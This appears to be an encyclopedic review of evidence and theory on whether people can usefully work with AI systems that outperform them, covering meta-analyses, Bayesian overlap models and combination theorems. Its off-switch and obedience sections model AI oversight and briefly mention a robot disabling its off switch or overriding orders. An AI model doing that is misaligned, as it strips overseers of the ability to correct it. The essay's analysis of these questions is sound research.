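# Whether humans can usefully collaborate with systems more capable than themselves

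## What it means to work usefully with a more capable system

Human–AI collaboration is work in which a person and an AI system both contribute to a single result, such as a diagnosis, a computer program or a decision about which reviews to remove from a website. Researchers in human–computer interaction have long asked how the two should share tasks and control. The question gets harder when the system is *more capable*, meaning that it does the task better than the person when each works alone. It need not be better at other tasks.

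Working with a more capable system can be useful in three senses. The person may do better with the AI than without it. The pair may do better than the AI would alone. Or the person's part may matter for reasons other than quality, because someone has to set the aim, give consent or take responsibility. The same piece of work can be useful in one sense but not another. For example, a firm's staff may be more accurate with a new tool than without it, but less accurate than the tool would be alone.

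### Augmentation and synergy

The first two questions have standard names. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, an MIT meta-analysis that pools 106 experiments, write H for the person's performance alone, AI for the system's alone and HAI for the two together. Then:

- *augmentation* means HAI > H
- *synergy* means HAI > max(H, AI)

With a more capable system, max(H, AI) is the AI's score, so synergy means scoring higher than the AI alone. Augmentation is much easier: a person can achieve it by copying every answer the system gives, since those answers are on average better than the person's own.

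In one of the meta-analysis's examples, the task is to identify fake hotel reviews. People alone got 55% right, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. This is augmentation without synergy, because the combination did 14 points better than people alone but four points worse than the AI alone. In another example, the task is to identify bird species in photographs. People alone got 81% right, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, which is synergy. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone explains this pattern by saying that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The two examples do not test that hypothesis.

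Both sets of scores come from an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), reported in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They scripted a mock AI to get 22 of 30 items right, though they told participants it was 90% accurate. It got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only two of five in one difficult group and one of five in another. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and some also saw a warning on the ten difficult items about how often the AI failed on that kind of item. Each arrangement had about 25 people per task.

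When identifying birds, only people who were warned about the AI's mistakes did better than both the AI alone and people without it. The AI confused red-bellied with red-headed woodpeckers, and people who saw its answers without a warning did worse on those birds than people with no AI. The warning removed this disadvantage. But the warned group's advantage over unaided people was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and a replication with more people could easily shrink it.

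The fake reviews are the odder case. A review is either real or fake, so anyone who knows that an AI is right only 20% of the time can reverse its answers and be right 80% of the time. A participant who followed the AI on the twenty ordinary reviews and reversed it on the ten flagged ones would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, without any skill at judging reviews. People who saw the warnings still scored below the AI's own 73%. They did no better on the flagged reviews than people without warnings, and Cabrera and colleagues suspect they did not know whether to override an answer that was probably wrong.

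Experiments score their tasks in different units, so a meta-analysis needs a common one. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual results), with a small correction for small samples. If people alone average 60 points on a test, people with an AI average 65, and the standard deviation in each group is 10, then g is about 0.5, which is conventionally considered a medium effect. Vaccaro and colleagues compute g for the human-AI pair twice, once against the person alone and once against the better of the two partners working alone, and found augmentation but no synergy in the average experiment.

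### More capable at what, and than whom

The mock AI was designed to score 73% on every task. That made it more capable than the participants at spotting fake reviews, but less capable at naming birds and sorting satellite images. People scored around 90% alone on the satellite images, and the AI gave them no significant help overall. So the bird task, though the clearer illustration of synergy, is not an example of working with a more capable system.

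A 2021 experiment by Lee and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues also describe, is a closer fit. Physical therapists assessing patients reached 75% accuracy alone, and the AI alone reached 87%. When the therapists gave the AI feedback on the features of each patient's case before it made the assessment, accuracy rose to 93%. This result shows that synergy with a stronger system can happen, though it is little evidence of how often it does.

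The choice of person matters as much as the choice of task. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, described as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. According to *"Better than a doctor"* (Park, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24, the system got 83% right on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and web search and 22% for physicians without them. On emergency admissions the gap was narrower, 80% to 47%. Park, citing TechCrunch, notes that specialists or teams handle the hardest cases in a real hospital. The study shows that the system is more capable than a generalist, which is weaker than showing that it is more capable than the doctors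 who would actually treat these patients.

Whether an AI system outperforms human experts can depend even on the time limit. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an older comparison on AI research tasks in which the best agents scored roughly four times as high as human experts when given two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Newer agents have probably changed the point at which experts overtake them, but a claim that a system is "better than experts" still means little without a stated time limit.

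By December 2026 this is a practical matter. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, match or exceed human baselines on particular types of task. AI systems have also proved theorems that had been open for decades. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the gains are getting harder to measure. Models lag on work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found that none of the AI evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable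 Tasks* (2026), and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

A more capable model can be more useful to the person working with it, at least on a task scored by time. In the pilot study behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants tried to make a model-training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because both groups had an AI, this comparison alone cannot show whether there was augmentation or synergy.

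### Collaboration, supervision and delegation

Suppose a travel site wants to remove fake reviews. It could *delegate*, which means handing the whole task to a classifier and accepting its result, so that whatever the classifier flags is deleted without anyone checking. It could have a moderator *supervise*, which means controlling the work without doing it. The moderator would set the rules, read a sample of the deletions each week and be able to switch the classifier off. Or the moderator could *collaborate* with the classifier by reading each review alongside its verdict and making the decision, so that the moderator's own reading contributes to the answer. In the experiment, the classifier was 73% accurate alone and 69% accurate when working with a person, so on those figures a site that cared only about accuracy should delegate.

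Writers on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, draw these distinctions differently. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as a transfer of authority to carry out a task, which is close to the sense above. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include responsibility, accountability and continuous monitoring, so its definition covers a good deal of supervision. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) takes four forms of supervision from earlier research: control in advance, planning together, monitoring in real time and review afterwards. Planning together is a borderline case, since a person who helps write the plan has contributed to the result. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the substance of supervision moves to planning and teaching before the agent starts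 and learning after it finishes.

Survey evidence in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) suggests that a person can want to stay involved in a task and also want AI to do most of it, so automation and human involvement may not be opposite ends of a single scale. People who wanted AI to lead an activity also wanted more of it automated, but wanting collaboration was not linked to wanting either more or less automation. In their written answers, 66.2% of respondents described assistance or collaboration, 48.0% described the AI carrying out work on its own, and 25.6% described both. The survey measured preferences, so it doesn't show which arrangement works best.

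### When the score is not the point

Some reasons for keeping a person involved still hold even if the AI scores higher on every case. Most obviously, someone has to say what a good result would be. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing a compelling logo, where success is a matter of preference and a person has to specify the values and respond to drafts. Another reason is consent, because a patient has the right to refuse an operation however accurate the diagnostician who recommends it.

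Responsibility is harder to assess, because a person can hold it on paper without being able to exercise it. Margondai and colleagues distinguish knowing what to want from being able to verify what one gets, and warn that without upkeep the second skill becomes "a signature on someone else's work". That seems right, and it means an argument from responsibility has to show that the person can check the work as well as sign it.

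Vaccaro and colleagues point out that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, augmentation is the sensible measure, since the AI can't be used alone. They add that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if that person catches rare and very serious errors. In radiology or bail decisions, a four-point drop in average accuracy could be acceptable for that reason. Whether people do catch those errors is a separate empirical question.

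### The claim under test

One view, much more demanding than the others, is that people must understand a model's *preferred reasoning structures* before they can collaborate with it. These are the concepts and steps the model uses when free to choose, as distinct from the explanation it gives people.

Weaker, related claims are common. *Rationalize* (2026) starts from the premise that meaningful alignment between humans and AI requires visibility into reasoning. *What Do You Mean?* (2025) calls a shared understanding of meanings and symbols essential to collaboration. The University of Chicago's *Rethinking AI as a Thought Partner* lists three requirements for a good AI partner, one of which is that people can understand the model. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work in which understanding the AI's reasoning can improve decisions, which is a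 much weaker claim than that such understanding is necessary. A person could accept all four claims and still doubt that anyone needs to learn how a model reasons on its own.

A person who knew a model's habits of reasoning might steer it better. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning* (2025) reports that models often fail to use, unprompted, the kinds of reasoning associated with success, and that automatic guidance towards better reasoning structures raised performance on complex problems by up to 60%. But software did the steering in that work, so it is a guess that human understanding would also help.

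How far a claim of this sort can be trusted depends on the evidence for it. A claim is *measured* if a study has shown it in the case at hand. It is *extrapolated* if the evidence comes from a different case, such as another task or an older or weaker system. It is *speculative* if people have argued for it but no one has tested it directly.

The bird experiment shows how the labels apply. There is measured but thin evidence that people told *what* an AI gets wrong can reach synergy without knowing *why*, since the AI was a mock-up with no reasoning to understand. Because the strong claim is about what people must do, this one case refutes it for simple classification. It could still hold for richer work, such as a research plan or a long proof, where a person engages with the steps as well as the answer. The view that a list of known failures would be enough there too is an extrapolation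 from a weaker partner on an easier task. The view that people will be unable to work with systems far beyond today's unless they first learn how those systems prefer to reason is speculative, because no such system exists to test it on.

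## What people can add to a stronger system

A person can bring two kinds of knowledge to a more capable system, and theorists have modelled both. One is evidence about the case, such as how a patient looked when she walked in. The other is knowledge of what people want, such as whether that patient would accept a risky operation.

### Value of information and marginal value

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has some private information H about an unknown fact Y, receives a signal A from an AI, and makes a decision. A loss function scores the decision, and lower scores are better. In the paper's clinical example, Y is whether a patient has a disease, H is what the doctor knows from her training and what she noticed in the consultation, and A is the AI's assessment, based on textbooks and past records.

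The *value of information* in a signal, v(S), is how much the signal would reduce expected loss if someone used it perfectly, compared with the best decision possible without it. A benchmark score says something about v(A), the value of the AI's signal alone. For a person who already has H, the quantity that matters is the *marginal value* of the AI's signal:

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

Marginal value can be much smaller than standalone value. An AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert radiologist may give her almost no new information. Marginal value can also be much larger, as in the paper's example of a rare disease that affects 0.1% of people. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of those who have the disease and 1% of those who don't. Among 100,000 people, 100 are ill. The doctor flags 70 of them, but also 999 healthy people, so a patient she flags has only a 6.5% chance of being ill,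 which is probably too low to justify treatment. The chance is the same for a patient flagged only by the AI. If both flag the same patient, the chance rises to 83.1%, which can be high enough to justify treatment.

The 83.1% figure depends on the doctor and the AI making their mistakes independently. If both react to the same kinds of harmless shadow on scans, they will flag many of the same healthy people. In the extreme case where their flags always coincide, two flags imply the same 6.5% chance of disease as one, but a doctor who assumed independence would still believe the chance was 83%. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*, which means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they partly repeat each other.

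Amin and colleagues prove a theorem that separates what the AI offers from what the person does with it:

realised gain = v(A | H) − penalty for misuse

The theorem holds for a family of loss functions that includes squared error. The penalty is the average distance between the person's decision and the one a perfect reasoner would make from the same two signals. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the person does worse with the AI than without it. The theorem is an accounting identity, so predicting the size of the penalty requires a model of how people make mistakes.

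### How overlap limits the person's contribution

In that model, Amin and colleagues assume a large pool of cues, which are small, noisy pieces of evidence about Y. The person sees some of the cues, the AI sees others, and each reports the average of their cues as a signal. The *overlap coefficient* λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person also sees. A signal's *precision* τ, the inverse of its variance, measures how informative it is and rises in proportion to the number of cues averaged.

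The paper is mostly about what the AI adds to the person. With a more capable system, what the person adds to the AI matters more, and the same definitions give this as v(H | A) = v(A, H) − v(A). The next few paragraphs use illustrative numbers that are not in the paper but are calculated with its formulas.

Suppose that someone has to estimate a quantity, and squared error measures the result. Background knowledge that everyone shares has a precision of 1, the person's own evidence has a precision of 1, and the AI's has a precision of 4. The person alone has an expected error of 1/(1+1) = 0.50. The AI alone has an expected error of 1/(1+4) = 0.20. A person who treats the AI's signal as independent of her own has an expected error of

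1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = 1 + 1 + 4 = 6

which comes to (6 + 8λ)/36. The overlap cannot exceed 0.25 here, because the AI has four times as many cues as the person and cannot share more of them than she has. At λ = 0.25, the AI already has everything she knows.

| Overlap λ | Share of the person's evidence that the AI also has | Error with ideal combination | Error if the person assumes independence | Error of the AI alone |
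|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.200 |
| 0.10 | 40% | 0.186 | 0.189 | 0.200 |
| 0.15 | 60% | 0.193 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 0.198 | 0.211 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.200 |

A person who assumes independence improves on the AI only when λ is below 0.15, which means the AI must lack at least 40% of what she knows. Above 0.15, she makes the result worse. At λ = 0.25, even an ideal combiner can do no better than copy the AI's answer.

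In this last case, the theorem shows that the person gains a great deal compared with working alone. The AI's marginal value to her is 0.30 and the penalty is about 0.02, so her error falls from 0.50 to 0.22. Compared with leaving the AI to work alone, however, her marginal value is zero and the penalty is the same, so she can only do harm. A single mistake in combining evidence is enough to produce this augmentation without synergy.

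The ideal column is for a person who sees the AI's overall estimate but not the cues behind it. If the AI listed its cues, she could set aside those she already had, and at λ = 0.15 the error would fall from 0.193 to 0.185. So it helps to know what evidence the system used. The model can't show whether knowing how the system reasons would also help, because both partners in it just average their cues.

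### What happens as the AI improves

Amin and colleagues assume that an AI improves by drawing more cues at random from a fixed pool of accessible ones. It then picks up familiar and unfamiliar evidence in roughly constant proportions, so λ stays about the same while the AI's precision rises. For a person who assumes independence, they find three patterns. If the background knowledge and the person's evidence both have a precision of 1, the patterns are:

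- **Overlap below 0.5.** The pair does better than either partner alone from the start. Once the AI's precision passes a threshold, the AI does better alone.
- **Overlap between 0.5 and 0.75.** A weak AI makes the person worse, because she counts the shared evidence twice and learns little that is new. A better AI produces synergy, and a still better one should work alone.
- **Overlap above 0.75.** Synergy never occurs. The person should work alone until the AI overtakes her, and after that the AI should work alone.

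The cut-off of 0.5 holds generally, but the upper cut-off, 1/2 + τ_H/(2(τ_0 + τ_H)), depends on how much the person knows. Here τ_0 is the precision of the background knowledge.

Synergy with a *stronger* system occurs in a fairly small share of these cases. At an overlap of 0.67, the pair does best when the AI's precision is between 0.68 and 1.10, and the AI is stronger than the person only near the top of that range. The upper limit rises to about 1.5 at an overlap of 0.45, and to about 5.7 at 0.10. To remain useful to a much stronger AI, a person therefore needs evidence that overlaps little with the AI's.

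In all three patterns the AI alone eventually performs best, and the paper calls automation "ultimately unavoidable" if people's use of AI stays "stagnant". An ideal combiner never does worse than the AI alone, because she can ignore her own evidence when it adds nothing. So a person makes the result worse only by misusing the signal. If people learned to allow for the overlap, the threshold would rise.

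The result also requires the AI to become precise enough to reach the threshold, which is easier to miss. In the paper's set-up, the AI can't access some cues, such as certain physical observations made on the spot. Suppose that the accessible cues have a total precision of 3, and that the person has 0.3 of this plus 0.7 that the AI can't access. The overlap is then 0.10 and the threshold is about 5.7, but the AI can never get beyond 3. Even a person who counts shared evidence twice still helps, because the pair's error is 0.224 and the AI's alone is 0.250. New sensors or new kinds of data could give the AI access to more cues, and Amin and colleagues accept that the overlap would then change. "Eventually" therefore depends on what evidence AI systems will be able to collect as well as on how good they become at using it.

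### Measured overlap

The same team has since tried to measure overlap. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adapts its earlier model to yes-or-no decisions and applies it to ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice exam questions alone and then with one of two older language models. The estimated overlap was 0.071 for GPT-4o and 0.127 for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. It varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to 0.04 in physics and roughly zero in moral reasoning.

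Even with overlaps this low, a person may have little to add to a strong AI, because λ is a share of the AI's evidence, and a strong AI has a lot of evidence. At an overlap of 0.071, an AI with 14 times as much evidence as the person would already have everything she knows.

Kong and colleagues also found that the workers' main mistake was undertrust, not correlation neglect. Workers gave the AI's signal only 0.285 of the weight it deserved, and GPT-4o alone did slightly better than workers who had its help. By the paper's formula, a person who gives the AI that little weight does worse than the AI alone once it is about 2.3 times as informative as she is, even with no overlap. The data ruled out workers ignoring overlap entirely, but there was too little overlap for the study to establish how well they allowed for it. So the original paper may have modelled the wrong bias for this kind of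 task, though its prediction that a strong enough AI will do better alone still holds.

Professionals can make both mistakes at once. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and also neglected how much those predictions overlapped with what they already knew. The two biases can partly cancel. In Kong and colleagues' model, distrusting a weak AI that mostly repeats what a person knows reduces the harm from counting shared evidence twice.

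Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure the marginal value of human judgments without assuming a pool of cues. They train one predictor on the AI's outputs and a second on those outputs plus the human judgments, then compare the quality of the best decisions each would allow. They applied the method to chest X-rays and found that radiologists' written reports contained useful information that all five AI models lacked, and that the models also added information to the reports. Blood tests, rather than the radiologists or the models, determined the correct answers.

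On a second task, spotting deepfake videos, the AI was clearly stronger than people. Its predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, compared with about 15% for people's judgments alone and only about 30% for judgments people made with the AI's help. Yet people seemed to use some information that the AI missed. For example, knowing whether a video showed a person with dark skin added more to the AI's predictions than to people's judgments.

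Guo and colleagues also tested directly whether marginal value matters when accuracy is equal. They built two AI systems to predict house prices, each with an average error of about 14%. One used two features of the houses that the 421 participants could not interpret, and the other used only features they could. The first reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points and the second by 5.96. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but it is small given that the researchers designed the systems to differ. A display showing where the first AI had information that people lacked increased the reduction to 6.94 points, compared with 5.96 for the same AI with no explanation.

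### When extra knowledge changes nothing

A person can know something the AI doesn't and still add nothing, if the knowledge would not change what anyone does. Suppose an AI estimates a 2% chance of disease, a radiologist's opinion would raise the estimate to 10%, and doctors treat only above 17%. The radiologist's opinion would improve the prediction, but the patient would go untreated either way.

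Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) measure this in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* with *boundary regret*, the value lost by sticking with the AI's preferred action after hearing from the human. They prove that the average boundary regret equals the value of consulting the human, which is v(H | A) when the set of actions is fixed. The average is zero unless something the human might say would make a different action better.

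They tested the idea with a chest X-ray classifier and five radiologists, each judging five conditions on 500 images. First they counted correct positive and correct negative decisions equally, which puts the threshold for action at 50%. In all 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, consulting the radiologist tended to be worth more in cases where the radiologist improved the prediction more. Then they counted correctly leaving a healthy patient untreated five times as much as correctly treating a sick one, which raises the threshold to 83%. In 18 of the 25 combinations, the radiologist's opinion now had no value, although the radiologist knew as much as before. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the opinion would have left the action unchanged 97.4% of the time.

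The study design probably overstates the radiologists' accuracy. Each radiologist was scored against the majority view of the other four on each image, so a radiologist could score well by sharing the profession's habits, including its mistakes. This affects how much the humans seem to know, but not the logic of the threshold.

The benefit of human review depends on which cases people review. With equal rewards and enough time for people to review 10% of the cases, choosing them by boundary regret gained about 0.088 points per case. Choosing the cases where the human was expected to be most informative gained 0.046, only slightly more than the 0.039 from choosing at random. Conversely, the doctor's flag in the rare-disease example is valuable precisely because it takes the patient across the treatment threshold, although it could never do so alone.

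### Why no simple rule for combining answers is safe

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that two partners cannot safely replace this modelling with a rule such as averaging their probabilities or following whoever is more confident. This holds even if both partners judge their own confidence perfectly.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions scored by the number of correct answers. Each partner is *calibrated*, meaning that when it gives a probability of 80%, the answer is yes 80% of the time. A rule takes the partners' probabilities and returns a yes or a no. A rule is *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the worse partner in every possible situation. That is a very low bar, but the theorem shows that the only reliable rules are those that always follow the same partner, except when another partner is completely certain.

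A small example, built with the method of the paper's proof, shows how sensible rules fail. A doctor and an AI assess 34 patients for a disease:

| Patients | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 80% | healthy |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | healthy |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | ill |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | ill |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | ill |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | ill |

Both are calibrated. The doctor says 40% for five patients, of whom two are ill, and 80% for fifteen, of whom twelve are ill. Alone, each partner gets 29 patients right. If they follow whoever is more confident, they get only 28 right, and averaging their probabilities gives the same result. The first two rows explain the loss. A partner who says 80% is right four times out of five overall, but always wrong when the other says 40%. Each partner can tell from its calibration how far to trust itself in general,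 but not how far to trust itself given what the other has just said.

The example also shows two ways to avoid this problem. If the doctor decides every case and the AI overrides her only when it is certain, they get 31 right. Peng and colleagues suggest this arrangement, in which one partner decides and the other corrects only obvious errors. It works equally well with the roles reversed. With a more capable system, the natural version leaves the AI in charge and has the person step in only when she is certain, since even well-calibrated 95% confidence gives no guarantee.

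The better solution is to record what each combination of the two partners' answers turned out to mean. Anyone who had seen enough earlier cases would know that 40% from one partner and 80% from the other means a healthy patient, and would get all 34 right. The warnings in the bird-identification experiment similarly told people how often the AI failed on a particular kind of picture. It also helps if the partners make independent mistakes, for the same reason that many independent jurors are more reliable than one, but nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI trained on human writing will do so.

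The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It shows that every rule fails in some situation, but not how often such situations arise. It also depends on counting right and wrong answers. Under squared error, the average of two calibrated probabilities is never worse than the worse partner. Finally, the theorem covers only rules that receive each partner's probability once. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) describes procedures in which two parties with different information exchange and revise predictions over a few rounds. These procedures are guaranteed to improve accuracy, and under certain conditions the result is as good as the best prediction that a chosen class of models could make from both parties' information. Partners who can go back and forth may therefore avoid a limit that applies to those who only pool their answers.

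### Knowing what is wanted

So far Y has been a fact about the world, which an AI with enough data might learn better than any person. But Y can also be what a person wants, which that person usually has the best access to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides the standard model of this advantage.

A robot's goal is to do what is best for a person. It can take an action worth some amount U to her, but it is unsure whether U is positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. If she always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot's information leaves both signs of U possible. A robot with this goal therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working.

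The reasoning is the same as for marginal value. The person's decision is a signal about U, and using a signal properly can't make the expected result worse. Her decision is informative because it depends on what she wants. A robot that treated the switch as a random event would gain nothing by waiting for her decision.

Real people make mistakes, and simple numbers (again an illustration, not taken from the paper) show how much this matters. Let the action be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the AI simply acts, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If a person can veto the action but makes the wrong choice at a rate of ε, the expected value is

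0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε

The veto helps as long as ε is below 0.4. Now suppose the AI is 95% sure that the action is good. Acting is worth 9 and the veto is worth 9.5 − 10ε, so the veto helps only if ε is below 0.05. With equal stakes, a person's veto is worth having only if she is wrong less often than the AI would be. If an AI became very good at predicting what people want, they would have to be wrong very rarely for their veto to help.

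Unequal stakes change this considerably. If the AI is 95% sure but a bad outcome would mean a loss of 100 instead of 10, the veto is worth having as long as ε is below about 0.34. A person who is wrong a third of the time is still a useful safeguard against a rare disaster, provided she recognises disasters as reliably as she recognises anything else.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, which is less harmful than the constant error rate used here. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error, including a constant rate, and to any belief the robot might have.

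The original paper's example of a bad veto is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it. Adults could end up in a similar position with much more capable systems. Someone may know that she wants her savings to be safe and still be unable to tell whether a complicated trading plan will keep them safe. ε covers both kinds of mistake. If she can only guess, ε is 0.5, and in the first example the veto reduces the expected value from 2 to 1.

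The model also assumes that the game happens only once and that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. The model further assumes that the robot is trying to serve the person, so its results give no reassurance about a robot that isn't. Designers also can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's calculations, extra uncertainty gave the robot a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, and this loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

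### When the AI's picture of human aims is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who repeatedly gives a robot orders that imperfectly reflect her preferences. The robot can follow each order literally, or it can use all her orders so far to estimate what she wants and act on that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot of the second kind never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and does better unless her orders are perfect. Over time, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best thing to do.

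In this model, the robot's knowledge can also come to overlap with the person's knowledge of her own aims. Once the robot has learned her preferences, her orders give it no new information. However, the model assumes that her preferences never change and that the robot knows which features of the world they depend on. Neither assumption is very realistic, because people change their minds and encounter situations that their earlier orders didn't cover. The person's advantage therefore probably lasts longer than the model implies.

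In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot whose model left out features the person cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than if it had simply followed orders. A robot that considered irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than a blindly obedient one.

An assistant that books trains might consider only price and speed. Suppose one train is slow and expensive, one is fast and cheap, and one is in between on both. The traveller asks for the middle train because it stops near her mother's house. No matter how the assistant weighs price against speed, one of the other two trains scores at least as well. The assistant can't make sense of the request, so it treats it as a mistake and books the fast train. An example in the paper has the same structure, and the robot in it never carries out an order that its model cannot explain.

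Mistaken beliefs can also do harm by making an AI overconfident. In the earlier example, where the action is worth +10 or −10, if the person's error rate is 0.2 and the AI believes the action has a 95% chance of being good, it expects 9 from acting and 7.5 from waiting, so it acts. But if the true chance is 60%, acting is worth only 2 on average, and waiting would have been worth 4. An AI that believes 60% when the truth is 95% also does worse than it could, because it waits and gets 7.5 on average instead of 9, but the person still gets to judge the action. The overconfident AI acts without asking her, so it loses the one signal that could have shown it was wrong.

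Milli and colleagues conclude that for now robots should err on the side of obedience, and they propose a way to detect a faulty model. A robot that estimates preferences using maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, because almost any single order makes sense under some set of preferences. The robot can therefore obey during a trial period while checking whether its model would have led it to follow each order had it come first. If the model often fails this check, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when its model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't. The orders came from simulated people with randomly generated preferences, so the result may not carry over to real people, whose mistakes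 are likely to be less tidy.

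## What experiments find when people and AI work together

On average, experiments find that people working with a strong AI do better than they do without it but worse than the AI does alone. People would get this result if they gave the AI too little weight or double-counted evidence they share with it.

### The split by who is stronger

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations performed better than people alone (by g = 0.64, a medium to large effect) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (by g = 0.23, a small effect).

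The averages hide an important difference that depends on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by g = 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination beat people alone by 0.74 but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Adding those last two figures suggests that the AI was ahead of people by about 1.3 standard deviations, and that its help closed a little under three-fifths of that gap. People would have closed the whole gap by copying every AI answer. Both estimates are rough because the two figures come from separate statistical models.

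The split is consistent with Malone's explanation that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of these systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the person's main task was judging when to trust it.

The same split could also arise if people simply trust the AI too little. Suppose one partner is a standard deviation better than the other, people give the AI's view 30% of the weight and their own 70%, and pooling their evidence adds half a standard deviation. If the AI is better, the 70% weight on the person's view lowers the pair's performance by 0.7 and pooling raises it by 0.5, so the pair ends up 0.2 below the AI. If the person is better, the 30% weight on the AI's view lowers it by only 0.3, so the pair ends up 0.2 above the person. People are equally good at judging when to trust the AI in both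 cases. The meta-analysis can't distinguish the two explanations, and they call for different remedies.

Results also depended on the kind of task. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, combinations scored 0.27 below the better partner alone. In creation tasks, where people produce open-ended work such as a text or an image, combinations scored 0.19 above the better partner. The creation result rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes inspiration with routine filling-in, so each partner can do the part it is good at. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, which pulls the overall average down.

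### The same pattern with generative AI

Margondai and colleagues object that this literature mostly predates frontier language models and often used simple classifiers, so its averages may not describe collaboration with current systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the successor to the meta-analysis, partly addresses this objection. It includes only experiments with generative AI, which hardly overlap with the earlier studies.

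| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Augmentation, g (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy, g (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

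If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation effect of 0.53 means the average person with AI scores higher than about 70% of people without it. The confidence intervals for the two reviews overlap, so the table is not evidence that collaboration has got worse. Excluding the eight most unusual experiments reduces the shortfall against the better partner to 0.20.

Newer studies did not clearly replicate the 2024 finding of a gain of 0.46 when people worked with a weaker AI. In these studies, combinations beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, synergy means beating the person alone, so the earlier gain may not carry over to generative systems. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that a language model's wrong answers are more persuasive than a classifier's.

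### How AI agents ran the review

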